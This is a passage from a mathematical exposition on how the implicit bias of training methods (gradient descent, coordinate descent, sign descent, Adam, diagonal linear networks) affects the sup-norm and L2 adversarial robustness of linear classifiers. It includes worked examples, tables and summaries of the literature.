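Its derivative is zero when (d − 1)a² + 2a − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is a = 1/(1 + √d). Substituting this value gives a loss of (1 + √d)/2. For d = 10,001, this worst-case value of a is about 0.0099, so the example is close to the worst case. Since the sharper bound holds for any number of training points, (1 + √d)/2 is also the largest loss that any separable data set can cause, in either norm.

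Moving a away from this value in either direction shrinks the loss:

| Size a of the 10,000 weak coordinates | Loss in sup-norm and L1 margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10.9 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a = 0.001, the weak coordinates supply only 1% of the Euclidean solution's output but make up 10/11 of its L1 norm. At a = 0.1, the strong coordinate supplies 1% of the output, and using it alone would improve sup-norm robustness by less than it would at a = 0.001.

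The loss is small when the weights have random, unequal sizes. For a vector with a uniformly random direction, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂, but the largest coordinate is only a few times the typical one. The bound on the loss then averages about 2.2 for d = 100 and 3.2 for d = 10,000, and it grows like √log d. Ribeiro and Schön found the same factor of 0.8√d in simulations of noise-free least-L2-norm regression with random inputs. The mismatch can therefore be small even when the L1 norm is close to its maximum of √d‖w‖₂.

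With several noisy examples, some weak coordinates may point toward the wrong label, and the loss of robustness also depends on the number of examples. A layered model trained on this single point can reach a different solution, depending on the scale of its initial weights.

### Losses of other solutions

The minimum-L1 classifier can lose more L2 margin than the Euclidean solution can lose in the sup-norm. With 10,000 coordinates, the first equal to 0.0101 and the rest 0.01, the minimum-L1 classifier uses only the first. Its sup-norm margin is 1% larger than the Euclidean solution's (0.0101 against 0.0100), but its L2 margin is 99 times smaller (0.0101 against 1). *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a loss of order √d also occurs with a curved boundary. For two classes on concentric spheres, the boundary that is best in the sup-norm is closer to the data in L2 distance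 than the best L2 boundary by a factor of that order.

Sign gradient descent does worse than gradient descent against sup-norm attacks. On the one-point example, it moves every weight by the same amount, so it reaches the table's third classifier, which has equal weights and a sup-norm margin about half that of the Euclidean solution. If the weak coordinates shrink to 0.0001, the Euclidean solution's sup-norm margin rises to 0.5, while that of equal weights is 0.0002. Sign descent can thus lose a factor of order d in the worst case.

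Adam can also be biased toward the weights of least sup-norm. Gronich and Vardi (2026) discuss this in *Watch Your Step* for a continuous-time version of Adam without the small constant in its update. For a linear classifier, the bias holds when the learning rate decays as a power of time and the weights converge in direction. At a constant learning rate, their proof needs the gradient to converge in direction to a vector with no zero coordinates.

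A classifier that resists both sup-norm and L1 attacks may not exist. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for a distribution with one strong feature and many weak ones, no classifier, linear or otherwise, has a lower average error under the two attacks than one that ignores its input.

### The effect of dimension and the effect of the mismatch

High dimension makes sup-norm attacks strong against any linear classifier with dense weights, whatever procedure trained it. This is the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. The norm mismatch is only the gap between the Euclidean solution and the best linear classifier for the same data. A small sup-norm margin can come from either, as the following product shows:

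(L2 margin of ŵ / sup-norm margin of ŵ) = (L2 margin of ŵ / best sup-norm margin) × (best sup-norm margin / sup-norm margin of ŵ).

The left side equals ‖ŵ‖₁/‖ŵ‖₂, which is at most √d. The first factor on the right depends only on the data, and the second is the mismatch. Both factors are at least 1.

| Training point | ‖ŵ‖₁/‖ŵ‖₂ | Factor due to the data | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of 1 and 10,000 of 0.01 | 71.4 | 1.41 | 50.5 |
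| 10,000 coordinates of 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

On the second point, changing every coordinate by 0.01 can reduce the input to zero, so no linear classifier through the origin withstands it. The Euclidean solution has an L2 margin of 1 and a sup-norm margin of only 0.01, but a different training procedure could not improve the sup-norm margin.

A regression example by Ribeiro and Schön isolates the effect of dimension in the same way. Each of the d features is an equally weak and noisy measurement of the target. As d grows, the best predictor's mean squared error falls like 1/d, while its error under a sup-norm attack of fixed size grows at least in proportion to d. The predictor's weights have an L1 norm of √d, the smallest possible for a linear predictor that is right on average.

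How fast vulnerability grows with the dimension d depends on how the weights and inputs change as d grows. Goodfellow and colleagues estimate that the output changes by εmd, treating the average weight size m as fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, object that typical weights shrink as inputs are added. The usual initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/d to keep the output's size stable, so m is of order 1/√d and the change grows like √d instead of d.

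Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raise a more basic objection. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the image grows, the clean output also grows in proportion to d, and the relative effect of the attack stays constant. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. The L2 norm of the perturbation that caused 99% of the test digits to be misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31. But the larger image had 51 times as many pixels, so the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.155.

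Suppose we enlarge every image by copying each pixel k times. The Euclidean solution then splits each weight equally among the k copies. The outputs and the L1 norm of the weights do not change, so the sup-norm margin doesn't either, while the L2 margin grows by a factor of √k. The best possible sup-norm margin also stays the same, so the mismatch is unchanged even though its ceiling, (1 + √d)/2, has risen.

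A classifier with dense weights can even have a large sup-norm margin. Tanay and Griffin describe images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is noise and whose right half is all black (0) in one class and all white (1) in the other. Their classifier puts nearly equal weights on the 5,000 pixels of the right half. To reach the boundary, a sup-norm attack must change each of those pixels by 0.5, which turns the whole half mid-grey. The linearity argument correctly gives the size of the change in the output, but whether that change flips the prediction depends on how much signal the coordinates carry.

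The scale of the inputs matters for the same reason. Ribeiro and Schön's simulations suggest that, for independent features of unit variance and a fixed number of examples, the L1 norm of the least-L2-norm solution stays roughly constant as features are added. If they rescale the inputs so that the expected Euclidean length of an input stays constant, this norm grows like √d, where d is the number of features, and a sup-norm attack of fixed size becomes steadily stronger.

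Comparisons between norms also depend on the attack budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose setting the L2 budget to √d times the sup-norm budget, so that both allow changes of the same typical size per pixel. With these budgets, an L2 attack can change a linear output at least as much as a sup-norm attack can, since √d‖w‖₂ ≥ ‖w‖₁. The mismatch does not depend on this convention, because it is a difference between two classifiers under the same norm.

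For the same reason, tests of a single linear classifier cannot reveal a mismatch. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) considers plots of a classifier's error against the size of the attack, and notes that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for a linear classifier. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, report that a sup-norm attack of 0.12 cut the accuracy of a linear support vector machine on 3s and 7s from 98.2% to 0%. This result does not show how a linear classifier chosen for its sup-norm margin would have done.

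### Measurements on linear classifiers

Faghri and colleagues made the comparison on synthetic data. They drew training points from a standard normal distribution in d = 100 dimensions and labelled them with a random linear separator, also drawn from a normal distribution and therefore dense. They reduced the number of examples n from 100 to about 3, so the ratio d/n ran from 1 to 32. They trained linear classifiers for 10,000 steps by coordinate descent, gradient descent with line search and sign gradient descent, tuned each method's settings and repeated every run with three random seeds. Their baselines were explicit penalties and a convex solver that computes the largest margin directly.

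As the theory predicts, coordinate descent had the largest margin against sup-norm attacks, gradient descent against L2 attacks and sign gradient descent against L1 attacks. (The main text once credits coordinate descent with the L2 result, but the same passage in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) correctly credits gradient descent.) Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the convex solver's margin, which Faghri and colleagues attribute to its slower convergence.

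The gaps between the methods' margins widened as d/n grew. The paper plots the margins without giving numerical values. Because d stays at 100, a higher d/n means fewer examples, and removing examples can raise the best margin in each norm but never lower it. The difference between two margins can therefore grow even if their ratio does not.

This kind of data also limits how large the ratio can be. Rotating the normal distribution leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent from zero rotates its solution along with the data, so the Euclidean solution points in a uniformly random direction. At d = 100, it loses at most a factor of about 2.2 in sup-norm margin on average, compared with a worst case of 5.5. The experiment confirms which norm each method favours, but it cannot show how severe the mismatch becomes when a few coordinates are much stronger than the rest.

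Earlier evidence from real images came from pruning, which sets small weights to zero. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits from ten initializations, reaching 99.17% accuracy on 1s against 7s and 92.26% on all ten digits. They then removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained, and repeated this 16 times. They measured sup-norm robustness by accuracy under an attack of size 0.1, and L2 robustness by the average distance an attack had to cover.

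Sparser classifiers tended to be more accurate under the sup-norm attack until pruning began to harm accuracy on clean images. L2 robustness stayed level or fell slightly. For 1s against 7s, the first round of pruning lowered the average L2 distance by less than half a percent under each of two attacks, from 2.0103 to 2.0009 under one and from 2.3151 to 2.3061 under the other.

These changes are in the directions that a norm mismatch predicts, since concentrating the weights on fewer pixels tends to lower their L1 norm relative to their L2 norm. They do not measure the size of the mismatch, because Guo and colleagues averaged over test images instead of taking the nearest training point, and because pruning small weights does not generally find the minimum-L1 classifier. Their theorem on sup-norm robustness also gives only an upper limit, which rises as the L1 norm of the weights falls, so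 a sparse classifier can be more robust but is not guaranteed to be.

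## Data in which only a few features carry the signal

The largest losses of sup-norm robustness so far came from a single training point whose coordinates all agreed with the label. Real training sets have many examples, and many coordinates are unrelated to the label. These irrelevant coordinates alone can cause a large loss of robustness. When one coordinate determines the label and thousands of others are noise, the Euclidean max-margin classifier uses the noise to enlarge its L2 margin, and a sup-norm attack exploits the weights it puts on those noise coordinates.

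### How noise enters the weights

Suppose each input has d + 1 coordinates. The first equals the label times a positive number μ, and the other d are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. There are n training examples, with d much larger than n, and the classifier has no offset. Multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, gives the signed input sᵢ = (μ, zᵢ), where zᵢ is a vector of d noise values whose distribution is unchanged by the multiplication. A classifier with weight a on the first coordinate and weights v on the noise has signed output aμ + v·zᵢ on example i.

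A classifier with a = 1/μ and v = 0 classifies every input correctly, but gradient descent converges instead to the Euclidean max-margin solution. That solution is a combination Σ αᵢsᵢ of training examples with non-negative coefficients, so its noise weights are v = Σ αᵢzᵢ. When there are at least as many noise coordinates as examples, the vectors zᵢ are linearly independent, so v cannot be zero.

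The size of v follows from the geometry of high-dimensional noise. Each zᵢ has squared length close to σ²d, while the inner product of two different ones is typically only σ²√d in size. Treat them as orthogonal and give every example the same coefficient α. The signed output on each training example is then

nαμ² + ασ²d,

where the first term comes from the signal and the second from the example's own noise. Setting the output to 1 gives α = 1/(nμ² + σ²d). Every coefficient is positive and every output equals 1, so the optimality conditions of the support vector machine hold. The signal supplies a share nμ²/(nμ² + σ²d) of each training output, and memorized noise supplies the rest.

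The squared length of these weights is nα, so the L2 margin is √(μ² + σ²d/n), compared with μ for the signal alone. Each example's noise gives the classifier a direction it can use to increase that example's distance from the boundary with almost no effect on the others.

When μ = 1, σ = 0.1, d = 10,000 and n = 100, nμ² and σ²d are both 100, and α = 1/200. The signal weight is 0.5. Each noise weight is 1/200 times a sum of 100 noise values, so it has standard deviation 0.005 and average absolute value 0.004. The noise weights together have an L1 norm of about 39.9, and adding the signal weight gives 40.4. The training sup-norm margin is therefore 1/40.4 ≈ 0.025, while the classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1.

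Treating the noise vectors as orthogonal is a good approximation at these values. The inner products between different noise vectors are about 1 in size, and 99 of them typically add up to about 10, while each vector's squared length is 100. The exact coefficients vary by roughly 10% from example to example and stay positive. Averaging over the noise without assuming orthogonality gives a signal weight of 0.503 instead of 0.500.

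### Accuracy and robustness on new points

The noise in a new point is independent of v, so the memorized part of the output disappears. The signed output then has mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ‖v‖₂ = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Zero is ten standard deviations below the mean, so clean errors almost never occur. A sup-norm attack of size ε lowers every signed output by 40.4ε.

| Size of the sup-norm attack | Mean signed output | Accuracy on new points |
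|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.010 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.0124 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.015 | −0.11 | 2% |

Changing each coordinate by about an eighth of its natural noise therefore reduces an almost perfect classifier to guessing. The signal-only classifier withstands any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1.

Overfitting accounts for part of this gap. On new points, the Euclidean solution's output lacks the half that comes from memorization, so a perturbation half as large as on training points is enough to change the classification, whatever the norm. The Euclidean solution has the larger L2 margin on the training set (1.41 against 1), but new points lie at an average L2 distance of only 0.5/0.707 ≈ 0.71 from its boundary, so the signal-only classifier is better on them even against L2 attacks. That advantage is only a factor of 1.4, though, compared with 81 against sup-norm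 attacks.

Adding examples at first moves the training margin and the robustness on new points in opposite directions:

| Examples n | Signal's share of the training output | Training sup-norm margin | Attack that halves accuracy to 50% or below | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.126 | 0.0013 | 16% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.043 | 0.0039 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.025 | 0.012 | almost 0 |
| 400 | 80% | 0.031 | 0.024 | almost 0 |

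The classifier trained on a single example has the largest training margin in the table and is the least robust on new points. A sup-norm margin on training data can therefore be a poor predictor of robustness when the classifier has memorized noise.

Stopping gradient descent early does not help here. At w = 0 every example has the same influence on the gradient, so the first step goes along Σ sᵢ, which is already almost the direction of the Euclidean solution. Gradient descent therefore gets close to that direction without the slow logarithmic convergence seen earlier.

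### Why the L1 norm favours the signal

The dual of the minimum-L1 problem supplies lower bounds on the L1 norm of any w whose signed outputs are all at least 1. Choose any non-negative coefficients αᵢ for which every coordinate of Σ αᵢsᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Then any such w satisfies

Σ αᵢ ≤ Σ αᵢ(w·sᵢ) = w·(Σ αᵢsᵢ) ≤ ‖w‖₁.

Give all examples the equal weight αᵢ = 1/(nμ). The first coordinate of the combination is then exactly 1. Each noise coordinate is an average of n noise values divided by μ, with standard deviation σ/(μ√n), and the largest of d such averages is about σ√(2 ln d/n)/μ in size. If

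σ√(2 ln d/n) < μ,

all the coordinates are within bounds, and no separating classifier with outputs of at least 1 has an L1 norm below Σ αᵢ = 1/μ. The signal-only classifier attains that value. It is also the only one that does, because any weight on a noise coordinate makes the last inequality strict. In the example the left side is 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043, far below μ = 1.

The two norms thus need very different amounts of data. If μ = σ and d = 10,000, the minimum-L1 classifier discards all the noise once n exceeds 2 ln d, or about 19 examples. The Euclidean solution needs on the order of 10,000 examples before the signal supplies half of its training output. Ng's comparison of L1 and L2 penalties found the same contrast for clean accuracy, with the number of examples needed growing logarithmically in d under L1 and linearly under L2.

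The condition is sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. Let κ be the largest sup-norm margin that the noise coordinates alone can achieve on the training set. A classifier with L1 norm 1 and weight a on the signal has a margin of at most |a|μ + (1 − |a|)κ. The best choice therefore puts all the weight on the signal if μ exceeds κ and none if μ is below κ, in which case accuracy on new points drops to 50%. For the noise in the example, κ lies between 0.0125, the sup-norm margin of the Euclidean solution for the noise alone, and 0.043, the upper bound from the dual. The Euclidean solution always keeps some weight on the signal, but with μ as low as 0.043 it classifies only about 51% of new points correctly.

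### Spreading the signal over more coordinates

In this example, the signal still has Euclidean length 1 but is divided equally among k of 10,000 coordinates, so each of those k has mean 1/√k times the label. Every coordinate has noise of standard deviation 0.1, and n is still 100. Rotating the inputs turns any of these data sets into any other, so k affects only the Euclidean solution's orientation relative to the coordinate axes, not its clean accuracy. The solution's signed output on a new point again has mean 0.5, now with standard deviation 0.07.

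| Signal coordinates k | Attack that halves the Euclidean solution's accuracy | Attack that halves any classifier's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0124 | 1 | 81 |
| 100 | 0.0112 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 2,500 | 0.0091 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0086 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

The third column is 1/√k because shifting each signal coordinate by its mean makes the two classes identical. As the signal spreads over more coordinates, the best achievable robustness falls while the Euclidean solution's robustness stays about the same, so the gap between them shrinks. When all 10,000 coordinates carry signal and there is no noise, every signed input equals the earlier training point with 10,000 coordinates of 0.01, for which the Euclidean solution already has the best possible sup-norm margin.

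Minimizing the L1 norm can reduce clean accuracy when the signal is dense. With 100 training examples of this kind, the minimum-L1 classifier has at most 100 nonzero weights, a general property of such linear programs. For k = 10,000, its mean output on a new point is at most 0.01‖w‖₁. The output's standard deviation is 0.1‖w‖₂, which is at least 0.01‖w‖₁ when only 100 weights are nonzero. The mean is therefore at most one standard deviation above zero, so clean accuracy cannot exceed 84%. The Euclidean solution's mean output is seven standard deviations above zero, so it makes almost no errors on clean data.

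Between these extremes, the dual argument implies that if the signal coordinates are free of noise, the minimum-L1 classifier puts no weight on the others as long as 1/√k is above 0.043, or k is at most about 540. The minimum-L1 problem then has many solutions, because any non-negative division of the weight among the signal coordinates gives the same sup-norm margin on the training set.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study intermediate sparsity when the target is a number instead of a class. In their model, s of the d features have true weight 1, the others have weight 0, and each feature has variance 1/d. If s grows faster than √(d/log d), which is about 33 for d = 10,000, a sup-norm attack of size 1/s is small compared with the largest coordinate of a typical input. Yet for any model that keeps its ordinary error below a fixed fraction of the signal's variance,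 the attack causes a squared error that does not shrink as d grows. When s is much smaller than d, always predicting zero gives a lower error under the same attack.

That comparison uses absolute error, but the targets have a spread of only √(s/d). An attack of size 1/√(sd), which is 1/√s times the size of a typical coordinate, is enough to change the true model's prediction by √(s/d). Relative to the targets, vulnerability therefore grows gradually with s instead of appearing only past a threshold.

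Images are rarely sparse in their pixels but are often nearly sparse after a wavelet transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of localized patterns. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used this property to protect a linear support vector machine that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The accuracy of this kind of classifier fell to 0% in the test by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. They kept only the largest 2% of each image's wavelet coefficients and retrained the classifier. Attacks of size 0.25, on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, then reduced accuracy by only about 1% when designed without knowledge of this step and by about 4% when designed to account for it. The design of the second attack relied on the assumption that the perturbation does not change which coefficients are kept, so a stronger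 attack might do more damage.

### The best linear classifier when the class means are known

In the sparse model, the Euclidean solution is fragile because 100 examples do not average out the noise. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, remove this effect by asking which classifier is best when the distribution of the data is known. Let the two classes be equally common, with means m and −m and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Under a sup-norm attack of size ε, the signed output of weights w has mean w·m − ε‖w‖₁ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The best linear classifier therefore maximizes

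(w·m − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

Each weight should have the same sign as the corresponding mean, which turns the numerator into Σ |wⱼ|(|mⱼ| − ε). A coordinate with |mⱼ| below ε can only lower this sum, so its weight should be zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining weights should be proportional in size to |mⱼ| − ε. Soft-thresholding m, which moves every entry toward zero by ε and stops at zero, gives these weights up to scale. Dobriban and colleagues also prove the result for classes of unequal size, where the classifier needs an offset. If m has a single nonzero coordinate, larger than ε, they show that no nonlinear classifier does better.

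For equally common classes in this model, Dobriban and colleagues show that the ordinary best classifier, w = m, is also the best against L2 attacks smaller than the length of m. When the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, the ordinary best weights are Σ⁻¹m. Kumano (2026) shows in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that the best weights against L2 attacks are (Σ + τI)⁻¹m, where τ grows with the size of the attack. An L2 penalty in regression produces the same form. If the noise coordinates are independent, adding τI shrinks the weights without setting any to zero.

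Soft-thresholding does not change the direction of a mean whose nonzero entries are all equal, provided that ε is smaller than those entries. In the examples with k signal coordinates, the ordinary best classifier is therefore also the best against such sup-norm attacks, and the Euclidean solution falls short of it only for lack of data. A conflict that persists with unlimited data requires signal coordinates of unequal strength. Take m with one entry of 1 and 10,000 entries of 0.01, and let σ = 0.5:

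| Size of the sup-norm attack | Error with w = m | Error with the strong coordinate only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 2.5% |

With unlimited data from this distribution, logistic regression finds the direction of m. The resulting classifier has a tenth of the one-coordinate classifier's clean error, but it fails under an attack that barely affects the other.

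Dobriban and colleagues also give a version for finite samples. If the loss is −z and ‖w‖₂ is at most 1, training against sup-norm attacks produces the soft-thresholded average of the signed inputs. In the model with one signal coordinate, the average before thresholding is 1 in that coordinate and typically about 0.01 in size in the others, so it has almost the same direction as the Euclidean solution. Thresholding at 0.02 sets about 95% of the noise weights to zero and raises the attack size needed to halve accuracy from 0.012 to about 0.37.

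Early stopping also shrinks the weights, but it cannot replace thresholding. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Robust Linear Regression*, study gradient descent on the squared loss with unlimited data. Under L2 attacks, stopping at the best time gives an error within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum. But if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, gradient descent from zero only multiplies the true weights by 1 − e^(−ct) after time t, with c set by that variance, and never changes their direction.

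Their counterexample has two features with true weights 1/√q and 1, and an attack that can move the first feature q times as far as the second. The first feature accounts for only about 1/q of the target's variance but for nearly all of the vulnerability. If a model drops this feature, its error under attack goes to zero as q grows, while the error of every model along the path of gradient descent stays bounded away from zero. The attack is measured in a stretched Euclidean norm instead of the sup-norm, but in both cases gradient descent is vulnerable because it cannot discard a weak feature that is easy to attack. Using different step sizes for the two features fixes this case.

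### Training points close to the boundary

The minimum-L1 classifier recovers the signal perfectly in the sparse model partly because the signal is always exactly +μ or −μ, which leaves a gap between the classes. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers*, study data without a gap. All d coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the label is the sign of x·w*, where w* has length 1 and few nonzero entries. There is no label noise. They prove that the error of the minimum-L1 classifier on new points is of order

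(‖w*‖₁²/n)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021) had already established an upper bound of this order for weights w* that need not be sparse, so sparsity improves the rate by logarithmic factors at most. With one relevant coordinate, reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many examples. Stojanovic and colleagues cite other methods for sparse classification whose error falls like 1/n, for which ten times as many would be enough.

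The paper attributes the slow rate to overfitting of points near the true boundary. The closest of n points is typically at a distance of order 1/n from that boundary. The paper gives 1/√n, but the smallest absolute value among n standard normal draws is of order 1/n. The minimum-L1 classifier has a larger margin, of order n^(−1/3).

A rough calculation with one relevant coordinate explains that exponent. About tn points lie within distance t of the boundary. The bounds on κ above suggest that noise coordinates can separate N points with a sup-norm margin of about 1/√N, ignoring logarithms. To push the nearby points out to distance t, the noise weights therefore need an L1 norm of about t√(tn), which is small compared with the signal weight of 1 until t reaches n^(−1/3). At that distance, the noise weights have an L1 norm of about 1 spread over about n^(2/3) coordinates, so their Euclidean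 length is about n^(−1/3) and they tilt the boundary by about that angle.

This tilt lowers clean accuracy, but it should reduce robustness much less. By the same rough calculation, the noise weights have an L1 norm comparable to the signal weight's, so a sup-norm attack is stronger by a constant factor rather than a power of d. The Euclidean solution does far worse on such data. With n = 100, d = 10,000 and one relevant coordinate, its weights are close to Σ yᵢxᵢ, which makes an angle of about 85° with the true direction and misclassifies 47% of new points.

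Label noise makes the minimum-L1 classifier's error fall even more slowly. Stojanovic and colleagues prove that the error falls only as 1/√log(d/n) when a constant fraction of the labels is randomly wrong. Halving the leading term requires raising d/n to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Noise matters more in regression. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) recounts that the minimum-L1 solution that fits the data exactly generalizes well without noise but is highly sensitive to it.

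Points near the boundary also affect classifiers trained on perturbed examples. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, used 1,000 examples with 8,000 standard normal coordinates each, labeled by the sign of the first coordinate. They trained against sup-norm attacks of size 0.1. Once the classifier classified every perturbed training example correctly, training longer or weakening an L2 penalty increased its error on new points, with and without an attack. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ closely followed the error under attack.

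Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that a strong penalty in effect maximizes the average training output minus ε‖w‖₁, the same objective that leads to soft-thresholding. A weak penalty instead leads toward maximizing the smallest output. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, raising the output on each one requires many additional weights, as in the sparse model. Their simulations support this account, but they have not proved it.

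*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties of the form Σ|wⱼ|^r, again with normally distributed inputs and training against sup-norm attacks. The paper derives exact limits as n and d grow in proportion, with the strength of each penalty tuned. The L1 penalty (r = 1) gives lower error under attack than the L2 penalty (r = 2) when examples are scarce and attacks are strong. With as many examples as coordinates, the best exponent moves smoothly from 2 toward 1 as the attack grows, and is strictly between the two for moderate attacks.

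## Diagonal linear networks: how layered weights change the favoured norm

When only a few coordinates carry the signal, the minimum-L1 classifier withstands much larger sup-norm attacks than the Euclidean max-margin classifier that gradient descent finds. With the same data and loss, gradient descent can find the minimum-L1 classifier instead if we write each weight as a difference of two squares and train the numbers inside the squares.

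### The same classifiers in different parameters

A diagonal linear network of depth D computes f(x) = w·x with

w = u^D − v^D,

where the powers apply to each coordinate separately. Training adjusts u and v, and w follows from them. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, describe the model as a network with D layers of weights. Each input coordinate and its negative pass through separate chains of D multiplications, and the network adds up the results. The weight matrices are diagonal because the chains never mix. If all layers start with the same weights they stay equal, so one number per chain is enough.

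This model can express the same classifiers as a plain linear one. Setting uⱼ = |wⱼ|^(1/D) and vⱼ = 0 where wⱼ ≥ 0, and uⱼ = 0 and vⱼ = |wⱼ|^(1/D) where wⱼ < 0, gives any desired w. Any difference between the trained classifiers therefore comes from training, not from what the models can represent.

Training usually starts with every entry of u and v set to the same positive number α, which gives w = 0 for any α. Starting at u = v = 0 would also give w = 0, but every gradient vanishes there when D is at least 2, so the parameters would never change. The loss is no longer convex in the parameters, but gradient flow from the usual start still drives it to zero on separable data. Moroshko and colleagues prove that the average exponential loss at time t is at most 1/(1 + 2D²α^(2D−2)γ²t), where γ is the largest L2 margin.

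### How the weights grow at depth 2

Let gⱼ = −∂L/∂wⱼ be the force that the loss exerts on weight j. In the plain linear model, gradient flow moves wⱼ at the rate gⱼ. At depth 2, the chain rule gives

duⱼ/dt = 2uⱼgⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = −2vⱼgⱼ.

The product uⱼvⱼ then changes at the rate 2uⱼvⱼgⱼ − 2uⱼvⱼgⱼ = 0, so it keeps its initial value α² throughout training. The weight itself moves at the rate

dwⱼ/dt = 2uⱼ(duⱼ/dt) − 2vⱼ(dvⱼ/dt) = 4(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)gⱼ.

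Since (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)² = (uⱼ² − vⱼ²)² + 4uⱼ²vⱼ² = wⱼ² + 4α⁴, this becomes

dwⱼ/dt = 4√(wⱼ² + 4α⁴) gⱼ.

While |wⱼ| is far below 2α², the square root is almost constant and the weight moves as it does in the plain model, but at a different speed. Once |wⱼ| is far above 2α², the rate is close to 4|wⱼ|gⱼ, so the weight grows in proportion to its own size.

The equation has an exact solution. Let Gⱼ be the force accumulated since the start, the integral of gⱼ over time. The plain model has wⱼ = Gⱼ, and the depth-2 network has

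wⱼ = 2α² sinh(4Gⱼ),

which for large Gⱼ is close to α² exp(4Gⱼ). A feature with a modest lead in accumulated force therefore gets an enormous lead in weight.

The earlier training point has one coordinate of 1 and 10,000 coordinates of 0.01. The accumulated force on the strong coordinate is always 100 times that on a weak one, so in the plain model its weight is also 100 times as large. In a depth-2 network with α = 0.01, when the strong weight reaches 1, it is about 54,000 times as large as each weak one. The weak weights then have a combined L1 norm of 0.18 instead of 100, and the sup-norm margin is 0.85, compared with 0.0198 for the plain model and a maximum of 1. How close training gets to this maximum depends on α and on when training stops.

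### From the length of the parameters to a norm of the weights

With the exponential loss, the parameters grow without bound, so only their direction can converge. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) restates a theorem by Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, about this direction for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^L. Once gradient flow has brought the total loss below 1, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing their squared L2 norm subject to a signed output of at least 1 on every training example. The diagonal network is homogeneous with L = D, so the theorem applies to it.

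The parameters are thus still under a Euclidean bias, but the same length buys different weights. At depth 2,

uⱼ² + vⱼ² ≥ |uⱼ² − vⱼ²| = |wⱼ|,

with equality when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero. Adding up the coordinates, the least squared parameter length that produces w is ‖w‖₁. The shortest parameters that separate the data therefore give the minimum-L1 classifier, which has the largest sup-norm margin.

At depth D, the cheapest way to produce wⱼ again uses only one of the two parameters, at a cost of |wⱼ|^(2/D). The least squared length is then

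|w₁|^(2/D) + … + |w_d|^(2/D).

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, derived the same expression, multiplied by D, for layers with separate weights. For D = 1 the exponent is 2, the Euclidean case. If a single weight of 1 is split into 100 weights of 0.01, the sum falls from 1 to 0.01 at depth 1, stays at 1 at depth 2 and rises to 4.6 at depth 3.

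A KKT point need not be a minimum, even at depth 2. Vardi and colleagues give an example with one training point, (1, 2), in which the parameters of the second coordinate start at zero and so never move. Training ends at weights proportional to (1, 0). Scaled to give an output of 1, these weights have an L1 norm of 1, whereas (0, ½) gives the same output with an L1 norm of ½. They prove that the depth-2 limit is optimal if no hidden unit ends with zero weight. This condition is of little help here because many hidden units in a sparse classifier end with zero weight.

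Starting every parameter at the same α > 0 closes this gap because wⱼ = 2α² sinh(4Gⱼ). As the weights diverge, so does M, the largest |Gⱼ|. If |Gⱼ| stays below M by a fixed percentage, wⱼ becomes exponentially small compared with the largest weight and drops out of the limiting direction. In the limit, Gⱼ/M therefore equals the sign of the weight wherever the limiting direction is nonzero, and lies between −1 and 1 elsewhere. G is also a non-negative combination of the signed inputs, and the share contributed by examples other than the support vectors vanishes as M grows. These are the optimality conditions for the minimum-L1 classifier.

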